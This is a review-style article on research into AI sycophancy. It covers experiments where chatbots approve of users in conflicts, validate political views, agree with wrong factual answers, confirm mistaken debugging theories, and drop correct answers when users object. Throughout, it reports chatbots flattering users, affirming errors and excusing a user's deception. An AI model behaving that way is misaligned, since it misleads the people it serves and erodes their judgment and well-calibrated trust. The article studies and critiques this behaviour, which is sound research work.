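In the live chat, participants recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it over eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers told one version to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to regard them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both had to be polite and empathetic.

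The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were with approval than with disapproval. The two trust scores come from the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust and run from 0 to 7, while the other ratings run from 1 to 7. The style experiment's figures are for neutral-sounding replies.

| Outcome | Style experiment (804 people) | Source experiment (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
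| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Response quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. In the live chat, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.23 to 0.62 for performance trust and from 0.22 to 0.68 for moral trust. The approving chatbot scored about 8% higher on the first and 9% higher on the second, which means that the disapproving chatbot still scored about 5 out of 7 on both.

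Approval had a larger effect on how people judged the conflict than on how they judged the chatbot. Half of those who received approval apologised or admitted fault in their message to the other person, compared with three quarters of those who received disapproval.

The effect on how much people felt they were in the right was half as large in the live chat as in the style experiment, but the effect on performance trust was nearly the same. People know far more about their own conflicts than about a stranger's and probably already have a firmer opinion, so a chatbot may be less likely to change their minds. They could still think better of a chatbot that sides with them.

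In the style experiment, approval raised moral trust by 0.61 points when replies sounded neutral, but by only an estimated 0.04 points when they sounded warm. The confidence interval for the difference between these gains only just excludes zero, so the result is tentative. It resembles Sun and Wang's finding that agreement seemed less authentic when a chatbot was also complimentary. But a warm style made no detectable difference to how much approval changed people's view of the conflict, so warm approval apparently persuaded people just as well without making the chatbot seem more honest or kind.

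### Less trust in AI, but no less influence

The source experiment separates trust from influence more clearly. All participants read AI-written replies, but half believed a person had written theirs. Those who believed an AI had written theirs trusted the reply less, with the larger drop in moral trust. They also rated its quality 0.64 points lower and were 0.67 points less inclined to return to the same source for advice.

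The label had no detectable effect on how right participants felt they were, how willing they were to make amends, or how much approval changed either rating. If approval influenced people mainly because they trusted its source, a drop of more than a point in moral trust should have weakened that influence.

The AI label may have removed some of approval's influence without the experiment detecting it, but the results rule out that it removed most of it. The effect of approval on feeling in the right was 1.55 points, with a confidence interval of about a third of a point on either side. A comparison between two such effects is less precise, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of up to about half a point.

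One plausible explanation is that the replies contain reasons, and a reason can persuade people no matter who gives it. A reader who learns that the man tried to be discreet about the pregnancy can consider that fact without trusting the source. Labels and warnings affect what people think of the source but leave the reasons in place, which would also explain why the warning banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested lowered trust slightly but did not reliably change people's judgment of their conflict.

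### A reward for approval or a penalty for disapproval

The main limit of these experiments is that the comparison chatbot disapproved of the user. None of them included a neutral condition, so the gap in trust has two possible parts:

approving − disapproving = (approving − neutral) + (neutral − disapproving)

The first bracket is the trust a chatbot gains by approving of its users, and the second is the trust it loses by disapproving of them. In the live chat, the two add up to 0.43 points for performance trust, but the data can't show how large each one is. If nearly all of the total comes from disapproval, a developer could replace approval with neutrality and lose almost no trust. But if nearly all of it comes from approval, any chatbot that stops approving of its users will lose trust, however gently it does so.

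Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit, explaining that they found people often interpreted "neutral" responses as implicit approval. This is believable, since someone who asks "Was I wrong?" may well take an answer that never says yes as a no. A neutral condition would still have been useful, because if people trusted neutral responses as much as open approval, that would suggest they mainly want to avoid criticism.

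Other evidence is mixed. The experiment with 83 participants described earlier suggests that chatbots lose trust when they oppose people's opinions, but gain none by reinforcing them rather than staying balanced. However, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim et al., 2026) found that most people chose a sycophantic chatbot when offered several response styles. They chose it because it made them feel most understood, not for the quality of its advice, which suggests that approval has some appeal of its own.

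The missing condition also affects the findings on judgment. Participants rated themselves after the conversation, so the 0.49-point gap in willingness to repair the relationship could mean that approval discouraged people from apologising, that disapproval encouraged them to, or both. The study's title, which states that sycophantic AI "decreases prosocial intentions", is accurate only if the gap came at least partly from approval discouraging people.

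In the live chat, it isn't clear that disapproval was the better advice. A community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in the written scenarios, but for the live chat the researchers deliberately chose real conflicts in which either side might have a reasonable case. A chatbot that tells all 400 or so of its users that they behaved unacceptably will be wrong about many of them. This chatbot was "nonsycophantic", but it was no more impartial than the approving one.

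The researchers fixed both chatbots' verdicts before participants typed anything, so neither verdict carried any information about who was in the right. Well-calibrated trust would therefore have been equal on that question, but participants placed more trust in the chatbot that favoured them. They couldn't have known that the verdicts were fixed, however, and someone with good grounds for thinking they had behaved well could reasonably take approval as a sign of competence.

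### Political conversations

Experiments on politics used more comparison conditions. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o and rated their attitude to gun control, and how certain they were of it, before and after. Each person talked to one of four versions:

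- a sycophantic chatbot, with instructions to validate and affirm the person's perspective;
- a disagreeable chatbot, with instructions to question their beliefs and open them up to other perspectives;
- a default chatbot;
- a control chatbot that talked about owning dogs and cats.

The second experiment had 1,019 participants, used GPT-5 and changed the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

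*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a sycophantic chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while a disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control and also made people less certain. Attitude extremity is how far someone's opinion lies from the middle of the scale, so supporters and opponents of gun control can both become more extreme.

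These changes are small. After the conversations, the sycophantic and disagreeable groups differed by about 5 points in extremity. The live chat about personal conflicts produced a gap of 1.03 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 17% of the scale's length. This comparison is rough because extremity and feeling in the right are different measures. Many people have held their views on gun control for years, whereas the personal conflicts were ones where people might plausibly change their minds.

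Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the default chatbot did not make users' views significantly more extreme. But Cheng and colleagues found that in personal conflicts, widely used commercial models endorsed users about as often as the study's own sycophantic version did. So a default model may be fairly even-handed about gun control and still take the user's side in a family argument. Developers have a commercial reason to avoid political controversy, but much less reason to worry that a chatbot was unfair to a user's relative.

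People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbot more than the disagreeable one and consistently chose it. It also made them more likely to consider themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. As with the personal conflicts, people preferred agreement to active disagreement, which doesn't show that they would choose a sycophantic chatbot over a balanced one.

The third experiment separated the effects of facts and validation, which sycophantic chatbots usually provide together. Some versions gave facts about the topic, while others only validated the user's views or only disagreed with them. When the chatbots gave facts, people ended up with more extreme views after talking to the sycophantic one than after talking to the disagreeable one. Without facts, there was no detectable difference. Validation, rather than facts, made the conversations enjoyable.

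This fits the explanation suggested above for the source experiment, that people respond to the reasons in a reply whether or not they think highly of its source. It also bears on Meng's letter. Simanaitis quotes Cheng and colleagues agreeing that researchers should separate factors such as emotional validation and perceived authority, and they point out that a warm style did not account for their results. But a reply can validate someone in a cold style, and in their experiments approval always came with reasons. Rathje and colleagues' design comes closer to separating approval from the reasons for it, and its result suggests that a chatbot could stop flattering people and still push them toward more extreme views just by choosing which facts to mention.

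### How taking sides can look neutral

Rathje and colleagues found that people saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, even though the sycophantic chatbots favored the user's views. They did not measure trust itself, but seeing a chatbot as unbiased is part of seeing it as trustworthy.

People would make this mistake if they measured bias from their own position. Suppose that opinions on gun control run from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour), that a balanced account of the arguments would sit at 50, and that a user is at 80. Let *r* be the position that a chatbot's reply supports. Its real slant is the distance between *r* and 50. The user, however, measures from a point somewhere between 50 and their own view:

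perceived bias = |*r* − (80*w* + 50(1 − *w*))|

Here *w* is how far users treat their own view as neutral. A user with *w* = 0 judges bias correctly, and a user with *w* = 1 sees any departure from their own opinion as bias.

| Chatbot | Position *r* | Real slant | Perceived bias, *w* = 1 | Perceived bias, *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 80 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Stays balanced | 50 | 0 | 30 | 15 |
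| Disagrees with the user | 20 | 30 | 60 | 45 |

The agreeing and disagreeing chatbots are equally slanted, but the user sees the disagreeing one as far more biased. Even a user who corrects halfway for their own opinion can't tell whether the agreeing chatbot is more biased than the balanced one. The numbers are only an illustration, but they reproduce the pattern that Rathje and colleagues found, and they don't assume that anyone enjoys flattery. They also imply that a balanced chatbot is at a disadvantage with people who hold strong views, because it looks slanted to both sides.

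The wording of replies can make it harder to notice that a chatbot is taking the user's side. Stanford notes that models rarely told users outright that they were "right" and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language. One user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and said it seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. This reads like a counsellor's observation about the user's motives, but it excuses the deception.

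Omissions are even harder to notice. In the live chat, the approving chatbot was much less likely than the disapproving one to bring up the other person's point of view. The user had told the story from their own side, so a reply that kept to that side would not have seemed to omit anything. If the chatbot had asked how the uninvited sister felt, it could easily have seemed to be taking her side. A one-sided selection of facts about gun control is also hard to notice, because each fact can be true.

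Some participants in the conflict experiments described the approving chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Stanford reports that people called both kinds of chatbot objective at the same rate, and infers that they could not tell when a chatbot was being overly agreeable. That inference goes too far, because the comparison comes from comments that participants wrote after the live chat. Only about 7% of comments on the approving chatbot and 8% on the disapproving one mentioned objectivity, so most don't show whether the participant thought the chatbot was objective.

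Participants in the source experiment rated how objective the adviser seemed, and approval had a stronger effect on those who gave higher ratings. For each additional point of perceived objectivity, approval increased people's sense of being in the right by an extra 0.72 points and reduced their willingness to make amends by an extra 0.52. Cheng and colleagues warn that people who mistake uncritical approval for neutral advice may end up worse off than if they had asked nobody.

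Participants rated the reply's objectivity after reading it, so some may have called it objective because it had convinced them, rather than being convinced because it seemed objective. To test this, researchers would have to change how objective people think a chatbot is before it answers. The warning banner came close to such a test because people saw it from the start, but it did not reliably reduce the chatbot's influence. Either the warning was too weak to change how objective the chatbot seemed, or perceived objectivity matters less than the ratings suggest.

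## Agreement with wrong answers in tasks that can be checked

If a user says that Napoleon died in March and a chatbot agrees, the user can check an encyclopedia and learn that Napoleon died in May. Family arguments and opinions on gun control cannot be checked this way. Experiments with factual questions and technical tasks can therefore test how trust changes when a chatbot agrees with a mistake that the user could discover.

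### Three factual questions

Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, found that agreeing with users' wrong answers lowers their trust in a chatbot. One hundred people answered three factual questions, including the month of Napoleon's death. Half had standard ChatGPT, and the other half had a custom version told to affirm whatever the user believed, never correct them, and praise them enthusiastically. Participants gave an initial answer, asked the chatbot, and then gave a final answer. They had to use the chatbot on the first question but could skip it on the other two.

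Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answer on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 people with the sycophantic version. With groups of this size, the true gap is probably between about 20 and 50 percentage points.

Participants also completed an eight-item questionnaire, the Trust Scale for the AI Context, before and after the task. They rated statements such as "I am wary of the LLM" from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). On average, people who used the sycophantic version reported less trust afterwards on every item, while people who used standard ChatGPT reported more trust. The average drop in the sycophantic group was never more than one point on any item.

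These drops might mean that people dislike being agreed with, or only that they dislike being misled. To distinguish between these explanations, Carro showed half of each group the correct answer after each question.

| Chatbot | Participants who saw the correct answers | Participants who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Trust fell (p = .002) | No significant change (p = .26) |
| Standard ChatGPT | Trust rose (p = .01) | Trust rose (p = .03) |

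Carro concludes that sycophancy lowers trust whether or not people can check the answers. The questionnaire results support this only in part, because self-reported trust fell significantly only among people who saw the answers. But each group in the table has about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest fall among those who didn't see the answers. A better test would compare the changes in trust between the two chatbots. Among people who saw no answers, trust rose with standard ChatGPT and did not rise detectably with the sycophantic version, so there may be a real difference in this group too.

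People's behavior fits the conclusion better. Of the roughly 25 people who saw no answers, 16 used and followed the sycophantic chatbot throughout, which leaves 13 of about 25 among those who did see them. Both figures are far below the 94% for standard ChatGPT, and the difference between the two groups could easily be chance.

A larger problem with the comparison is that the two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as agreement. Standard ChatGPT could correct a wrong guess, while the sycophantic version repeated it. Anyone who trusted the sycophantic version less therefore had good reason to, but they might have had just as little trust in a chatbot that contradicted them and made as many mistakes. Without a third chatbot of that kind, the experiment can't show that agreement itself reduced trust.

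Carro also excluded 70 of the original 170 participants, either because they had not followed the instructions or because the custom version had given an accurate answer instead of agreeing. The second reason applied only to the sycophantic group, and it removed the conversations in which that chatbot might have earned some trust. The result therefore applies to a chatbot that never corrects anyone. Most real chatbots agree too readily on some questions and correct the user on others, which makes their sycophancy harder to notice.

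### How people grew suspicious without seeing the answers

The best evidence that agreement can itself cause distrust comes from the comments of the 16 people who followed the sycophantic chatbot without seeing any answers. Fifteen said its responses were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 said the reason was that it tended to agree with them. One of the few who liked it wrote that "it was nice to make me believe in my answer".

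Users can detect a chatbot that agrees with everything by asking it about things they don't know. Suppose a user has no idea in which month Napoleon died and suggests one at random. A chatbot that answers independently has a one-in-twelve chance of naming the same month, however accurate it is. If the user guesses at three such questions, the chance that it agrees every time is 1 in 1,728. After three agreements, a user who initially thought there was a 1% chance that the chatbot agrees with everything should think it 95% likely. With yes-or-no questions, three agreements would raise that probability to only 7%.

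Users are therefore most suspicious of agreement when they know they are guessing and many answers are possible, and far less suspicious when they have a theory that seems sensible to them.

The custom version was also exaggerated, as Carro acknowledges, so its gushing tone may have put people off as much as its agreement did. Many participants noticed something odd. When asked whether they would use language models again, 38% said they would under different conditions, for example with standard ChatGPT. They blamed the custom version or its instructions rather than chatbots in general. This makes the questionnaire harder to interpret, because people could rate only chatbots they already knew before the task, while some may have rated the custom one they had just used afterwards.

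Fifteen people followed a chatbot they considered unreliable, but it agreed with them, so following it meant keeping their own answer. Their choice shows little about reliance. People do sometimes rely on AI they distrust, for reasons other than agreement. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), eight students compared explanations from AI and from human experts. They trusted the experts more but relied more on AI, mainly because it was easy to reach and they could ask without fear of being judged.

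### Debugging with a chatbot that never corrects

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, found that sycophancy can harm people's work without lowering their trust. Twenty-four undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning tried to fix four planted errors in each of two programs, one that predicted which citizens had high incomes and one that predicted which wines were good. They had 10 to 15 minutes per program, and used a sycophantic chatbot for one and a corrective chatbot for the other. The researchers did not tell them that the chatbots differed.

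Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before either replied, another model with access to the solutions listed the student's likely beliefs and misconceptions. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to affirm those beliefs, supply code that fit them, and never hint at a better answer. The corrective chatbot got the same list but no instructions about agreement, and it tended to point out the mistakes.

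The income program, for example, was overfitting. It had learned its training examples so closely that it did badly on new ones. If a student suspected the opposite fault, underfitting, and asked how to fix it, the sycophantic chatbot would explain how in a detailed, friendly reply with sample code, which would help the student make the program worse.

The researchers then tested the repaired programs on new data. On their scale, 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant that the program did as well as one with all four errors fixed. Students averaged 49% with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one (p = .003). The 5% average was not reliably different from zero.

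Students asked the sycophantic and corrective chatbots about the same number of misguided questions and followed each about equally often. But they spent 47% of their time with the sycophantic chatbot over-relying on it, typically by pursuing a mistaken idea that it had confirmed, compared with 3% with the corrective one. One student, who received irrelevant code in support of a wrong theory, spent several turns trying to make it run and said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

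Before and after using the chatbot, the students also rated how sure they were that each of 12 statements about the program was true or false. Initially wrong beliefs improved significantly with the corrective chatbot but not with the sycophantic one. Sycophancy seemed to do less harm to frequent chatbot users. The estimates imply that it lowered their scores by about 4 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with about 22 points for less frequent users, although 24 people are too few to be confident about such a difference.

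Despite all this, the students' ratings of the two chatbots did not differ significantly for helpfulness, enjoyment or agreement with the statement "I can rely on the chatbot", which was the study's only rating of trust. Bo and colleagues describe the ratings as equal, but they chose their sample size to detect a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, so they could have missed a smaller loss of trust. Students did notice that their program had improved more with the corrective chatbot.

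In interviews, seven of the 24 participants described a difference between the chatbots related to sycophancy, such as one being more agreeable. Five noticed other differences, such as in the tone or the depth of the explanations, and 12 noticed no difference. One student said that agreement from everyday chatbots "makes me take things with a grain of salt", but did worse with the sycophantic chatbot and attributed this to asking it uninformed questions. Knowing that chatbots flatter people evidently doesn't guarantee noticing it while working on a difficult problem.

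Users could even trust the better chatbot less because it corrected them. One student, who was sure that the income program was not overfitting, ignored the corrective chatbot's accurate diagnosis and left the error in place. The student later rated the chatbot as less reliable because it had insisted on the diagnosis.

Sycophancy probably does less harm in ordinary use than it did in the experiment. An ordinary chatbot has no list of the user's misconceptions based on the solutions, so it would correct fewer of them than the corrective chatbot did. The researchers also encouraged students to start with their own theories, which gave the sycophantic chatbot something to agree with. In their tests, the two chatbots were about equally accurate on open-ended questions that contained no mistaken belief.

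### What users learn from feedback

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain why trust fell in one and not in the other.

| | Factual questions | Debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 people online, most with long experience of chatbots | 24 students with basic knowledge of the subject |
| What the chatbot agreed with | An answer, sometimes a guess | A theory about what was wrong |
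| How obvious the agreement was | Very, with constant praise | Less, inside a detailed technical reply |
| Feedback | The correct answer, for half of the participants | Scores for the program |
| Comparison | Standard ChatGPT | A chatbot with a list of the user's misconceptions |

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback separately. Participants answered two-option questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which tried to persuade them of an answer the researchers had chosen. On the first four questions, it argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. On the fifth, it always tried to talk participants out of a correct answer that they were, on average, 95% sure of. The researchers randomly chose which participants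 learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| GPT-4.5's record on the first four questions | Persuaded on the fifth, with feedback | Persuaded on the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People were much warier of the chatbot that had misled them when they received feedback. Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. These results come from 203 students who talked with the chatbot. Others saw only a one-line recommendation, which persuaded far fewer of them.

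The experiment did not vary sycophancy. Whatever its record, the chatbot agreed with each participant on two of the first four questions and disagreed on the other two, so participants could not judge it by how often it agreed. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants, described earlier, could, and without feedback they placed more trust in advisers who agreed with them more often. Together, the two experiments suggest that a sycophantic chatbot loses little trust among users who never learn the right answers, because they don't notice its errors and they treat its agreement as a reason to trust it.

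Even with feedback, people remained easy to persuade when they were unsure. In an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants saw a chatbot get four answers wrong in a row, then faced a fifth question on which they had little confidence. Even so, 61% adopted the chatbot's answer. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because people who are nearly guessing change their minds easily, but 61% is significantly higher. Novices are unsure more often than experts. They need feedback more but benefit less from it, because they have no better answer of their own.

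Feedback also doesn't show people why a chatbot was wrong. The same participants thought it about equally likely that the errors were mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had told the chatbot to mislead them (5.9). Likewise, a user who catches a sycophantic chatbot in an error about history may decide that it knows little about the subject, when in fact it was agreeing with a guess the user had mentioned. That user would then avoid asking it about history but keep mentioning guesses.

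Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion across these experiments. This doesn't show that flattery persuades people, because a chatbot has more opportunities to compliment someone who is already starting to agree with it.

The students who debugged programs did receive feedback, but it was less useful. They could see how well their program performed, but a poor score could come from a bad suggestion, a good suggestion they had applied wrongly, or another error they had not yet found. Several blamed the way they had phrased their questions.

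Beginners could also misread the scores. In the income data, one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, so a program that put everybody in the larger group would be right 91% of the time but would find nobody in the smaller one. Bo and colleagues also displayed more informative measures, but students had to know which ones mattered. By contrast, when the chatbot praised a participant for saying that Napoleon died in March and the participant then read that he died in May, they needed no expertise to see that the chatbot had misled them.

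Users therefore have a reason to distrust a chatbot after an error when they learn of the error soon, can trace it to a particular answer, and blame the chatbot rather than themselves. Obvious agreement can also give them a reason without any feedback, as it apparently did for the people who saw no correct answers but still realised that the chatbot was echoing them.

### Medicine and education

Patients and students often cannot check what a chatbot tells them, but research on sycophancy in medicine and education has mostly tested models instead of users. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), language models playing clinicians accepted illnesses that the researchers had invented for their simulated patients, and changed their diagnosis when a patient blamed an unrelated organ. *Check My Work?* (2025) tested how models respond to simulated students' mistakes. It warns that sycophancy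 could widen the gap between students by helping those who know more and confirming the misconceptions of those who know less. Neither experiment could measure trust, since no real patients or students took part.

Studies of medical professionals have measured trust or reliance alongside accuracy, but they did not vary whether the system agreed with the user. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a system called AICare with kidney specialists and obstetricians. The doctors rated their trust in it at 5.18 out of 7 and felt more confident in their decisions when they used it, but their diagnoses did not become significantly more accurate. They came to trust it by checking whether the factors it treated as important matched what they knew about the disease. This check catches absurd explanations but misses wrong ones that fit the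 doctor's expectations.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave these patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them, regardless of how reliable they thought the system was. Their own decisions may have hidden the error. Suppose the drug raises every patient's chance of recovery from 30% to 70%, and a physician gives it to 80% of the patients labelled sensitive and 40% of the rest. Then 62% of the first group will recover, compared with 46% of the second. This feedback seems to confirm the label, but the groups differ only in how many patients received the drug.

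## Changing an answer when the user objects

A user who can't look up an answer can still object to it and see what the chatbot does. Suppose someone asks whether Rome or New York City is further north, and the chatbot correctly answers "Rome". The user doubts this because New York has much colder winters, and replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The objection contains no evidence or argument, but the chatbot apologises and says that New York is further north.

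Users can easily miss a gradual shift toward their opinion, but here two contradictory answers are on the screen. There are three ways to explain them:

- The chatbot corrected an error, because it worked through the question again and got a different result.
- It never knew the answer. Both replies were guesses, and asking again might have produced "Rome" a second time.
- It gave way, dropping a well-founded answer because the user objected.

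When a chatbot apologizes and changes its answer, the user can't tell from the reply whether it corrected an error, was guessing, or gave way to the objection. Correcting an error makes it look open-minded, guessing makes it look incompetent, and giving way makes it look unprincipled. Users therefore have to judge by how sure they were beforehand. Someone who was certain the first answer was wrong sees a chatbot that can admit a mistake, while someone who asked "Are you sure?" out of habit sees one that is unreliable on simple facts.

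### What users can learn from a reversal

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 two-option questions and gets 80 right. The user objects to every answer. The chatbot then abandons 12 right answers and corrects 12 wrong ones.

| | Right at first | Wrong at first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot keeps its answer | 68 | 8 | 76 |
| Chatbot changes its answer | 12 | 12 | 24 |

The chatbot's accuracy is still 80%, since 80 − 12 + 12 = 80. But on the 24 questions where it changed its answer, the old answer was right 12 times and the new one 12 times, so a user with no opinion of their own has only a 50% chance of picking the right one. The chatbot was right on 68 of the 76 questions (89%) where it kept its answer, so an answer is more credible if the chatbot keeps it after the user objects.

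When the user objects, this chatbot drops 60% of its wrong answers and only 15% of its right ones. But it starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones, so it drops as many right answers as wrong ones. The more accurate a chatbot's first answers are, the more selective it has to be in dropping them before its reversals are worth following.

Most users who object do have an opinion. Let *c* be the user's confidence in their own answer before asking, and suppose the chatbot gives the other one. If their errors are independent, and the chatbot's readiness to change depends only on whether it was right, the odds that the user is right after a reversal are

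*c*/(1 − *c*) × 0.20/0.80 × 0.60/0.15 = *c*/(1 − *c*)

The chatbot's first answer divides the user's odds by four, and the reversal multiplies them by four, so the user ends up as confident as before the conversation.

| User's confidence before asking | After the chatbot disagrees | After it reverses | After it keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69% | 90% | 51% |
| 70% | 37% | 70% | 22% |
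| 50% | 20% | 50% | 11% |

The third column also gives the probability that the chatbot moved from a wrong answer to a right one. A user who was 90% sure should therefore think it 90% likely that the reversal was an improvement, while an unsure user should think it at most 50% likely. Both users are reasoning correctly. Users who are confident but mistaken are at risk, because the reversal replaces a right answer with their wrong one and gives them a reason to think well of the chatbot.

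Confident users may also get more reversals. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that models generally moved further toward a user's suggestion when the user sounded more certain, even though the wording added no information. If so, a reversal is weaker evidence that these users are right, yet they are the most inclined to believe it.

### How researchers measure reversal

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues used an "Are you sure?" test that starts with a question and an objection like the one about Rome. *Are You Sure?* (2023) described the FlipFlop experiment, which challenged ten language models in simulated conversations on seven classification tasks. The models changed 46% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17%, which means they changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The chatbot in the example above would have a reversal rate of 24% and no fall in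 accuracy.

SycEval, a test that Fanous and colleagues published in 2025, used more elaborate objections to answers about mathematics and medicine. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which reuses the test, describes the procedure. Language models grade the first answer and write the objection. The objection argues for a plausible wrong answer if the first answer was right, and for the right answer if it was wrong. In both cases the supporting evidence is invented. The objections come in four strengths, from a plain contradiction to a fabricated citation.

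According to UNU's *How Sycophancy Shapes the Reliability of Large Language Models*, SycEval classified 58.19% of responses from three models as sycophantic. In 43.52% of responses, the model changed a wrong answer to a right one, and in 14.66% it changed a right answer to a wrong one. *FIGS* objects that the total combines justified corrections with unjustified retreats.

UNU infers that the models are more likely to correct themselves than to abandon a correct answer, but the figures don't establish this. Every objection to a wrong answer supplied the right one, so a model that always adopted the user's answer would be counted as correcting itself each time. The result also depends on how often the models were right initially. If they were right on only a quarter of the questions, we would expect the same figures from models that changed their answers 58% of the time, whether they were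 right or wrong.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They replayed each conversation with the objection and again without it, then subtracted the second rate of changed answers from the first. This removes the answers a model would have changed anyway, for instance because it was guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers on longer arithmetic problems when asked again without an objection.

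On 240 short moral dilemmas, how often models changed their verdicts depended on the kind of objection. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 4.7 points more often when the user hesitantly questioned the verdict without offering another. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7 points. The models' rankings for the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated, so a model's score on an "Are you sure?" test is a poor guide to how it will respond when a user proposes a different answer. Nearly all the models changed their verdicts far more often on dilemmas where their own verdicts had varied from one attempt to the next, but Claude Opus 5 did not change its verdicts in response to objections even on those dilemmas.

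The arithmetic problems had correct answers, so Huang and Zhang could separate corrections from new errors, which a single reversal rate would combine. When a user objected, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. It showed numerical working in 15% of replies without an objection and in 70–91% with most of the polite objections, and at least 84% of the replies with working ended with the correct answer. Under a fairly confident objection, it gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points.

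The models in these tests ran mostly without their extended reasoning modes, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. The results show how differently two models from the same company can behave, but not how often users today will see a chatbot change its answer when they object.

### When changing an answer is justified

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a reversal should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. By this standard, a chatbot that accepts a user's lucky guess has made an unwarranted reversal, while one that follows good evidence may be justified even if its new answer is wrong. If an objection prompts the chatbot to check its work and it finds a mistake, the change is justified even though the objection contained no evidence.

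A user's objection can be weak evidence that the chatbot's answer is wrong, because users are often right. Suppose a chatbot is 80% confident in its answer to a two-option question, and the user is right on 70% of such questions. If the user disagrees, the probability that the chatbot is right falls to 63% (the odds fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7). The chatbot should keep its answer but be less confident in it. On such questions, an objection without reasons justifies changing the answer only when the user is more reliable than the chatbot.

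Reducing reversals can make a model hard to correct. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted an answer the user suggested with how often they adopted one from a trustworthy source, such as a textbook or an expert. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had first got wrong.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a trustworthy source's suggestion |
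|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much better on a test of sycophancy, but it also did not follow most of the well-supported suggestions. Telling models not to be sycophantic similarly made them less responsive to both users and trustworthy sources. A test that only counts how often a model abandons a right answer would reward a model for never changing its answer.

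Shapira and colleagues also found that models followed a user's false belief about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer. This suggests that the models treat the user's claim as stronger evidence than it is, even when the user won't see the answer. A user who thinks a model changed its answer to flatter them may therefore be wrong about the cause but still right to doubt the new answer.

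### Trust after a reversal

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to a chatbot that either keeps or drops a correct answer when they object, then measured how competent it seemed or how much they relied on it later. The available evidence comes from studies of stated opinions, inconsistent answers and real errors.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 American users of language models for *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. Participants read a description and an example of the principle that a model with a correct answer should keep it when conflicting information appears. Most agreed with the principle, and most said they would trust a model somewhat less and use it less if it broke this rule. But the description told them that the first answer was correct, which a user who objects doesn't know. People who disapprove of reversals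 in a survey may therefore still be content when a model changes its answer to agree with their own mistake.

People notice when a chatbot contradicts itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT sometimes changed its answer when they challenged it or asked again. This made some participants less confident, and one said, "I don't trust it as much." Another saw ChatGPT change the launch date of Tesla's first car from 2008 to 2006, asked three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer. Participants became more confident when they saw the same answer several times, which helps only if that answer is right.

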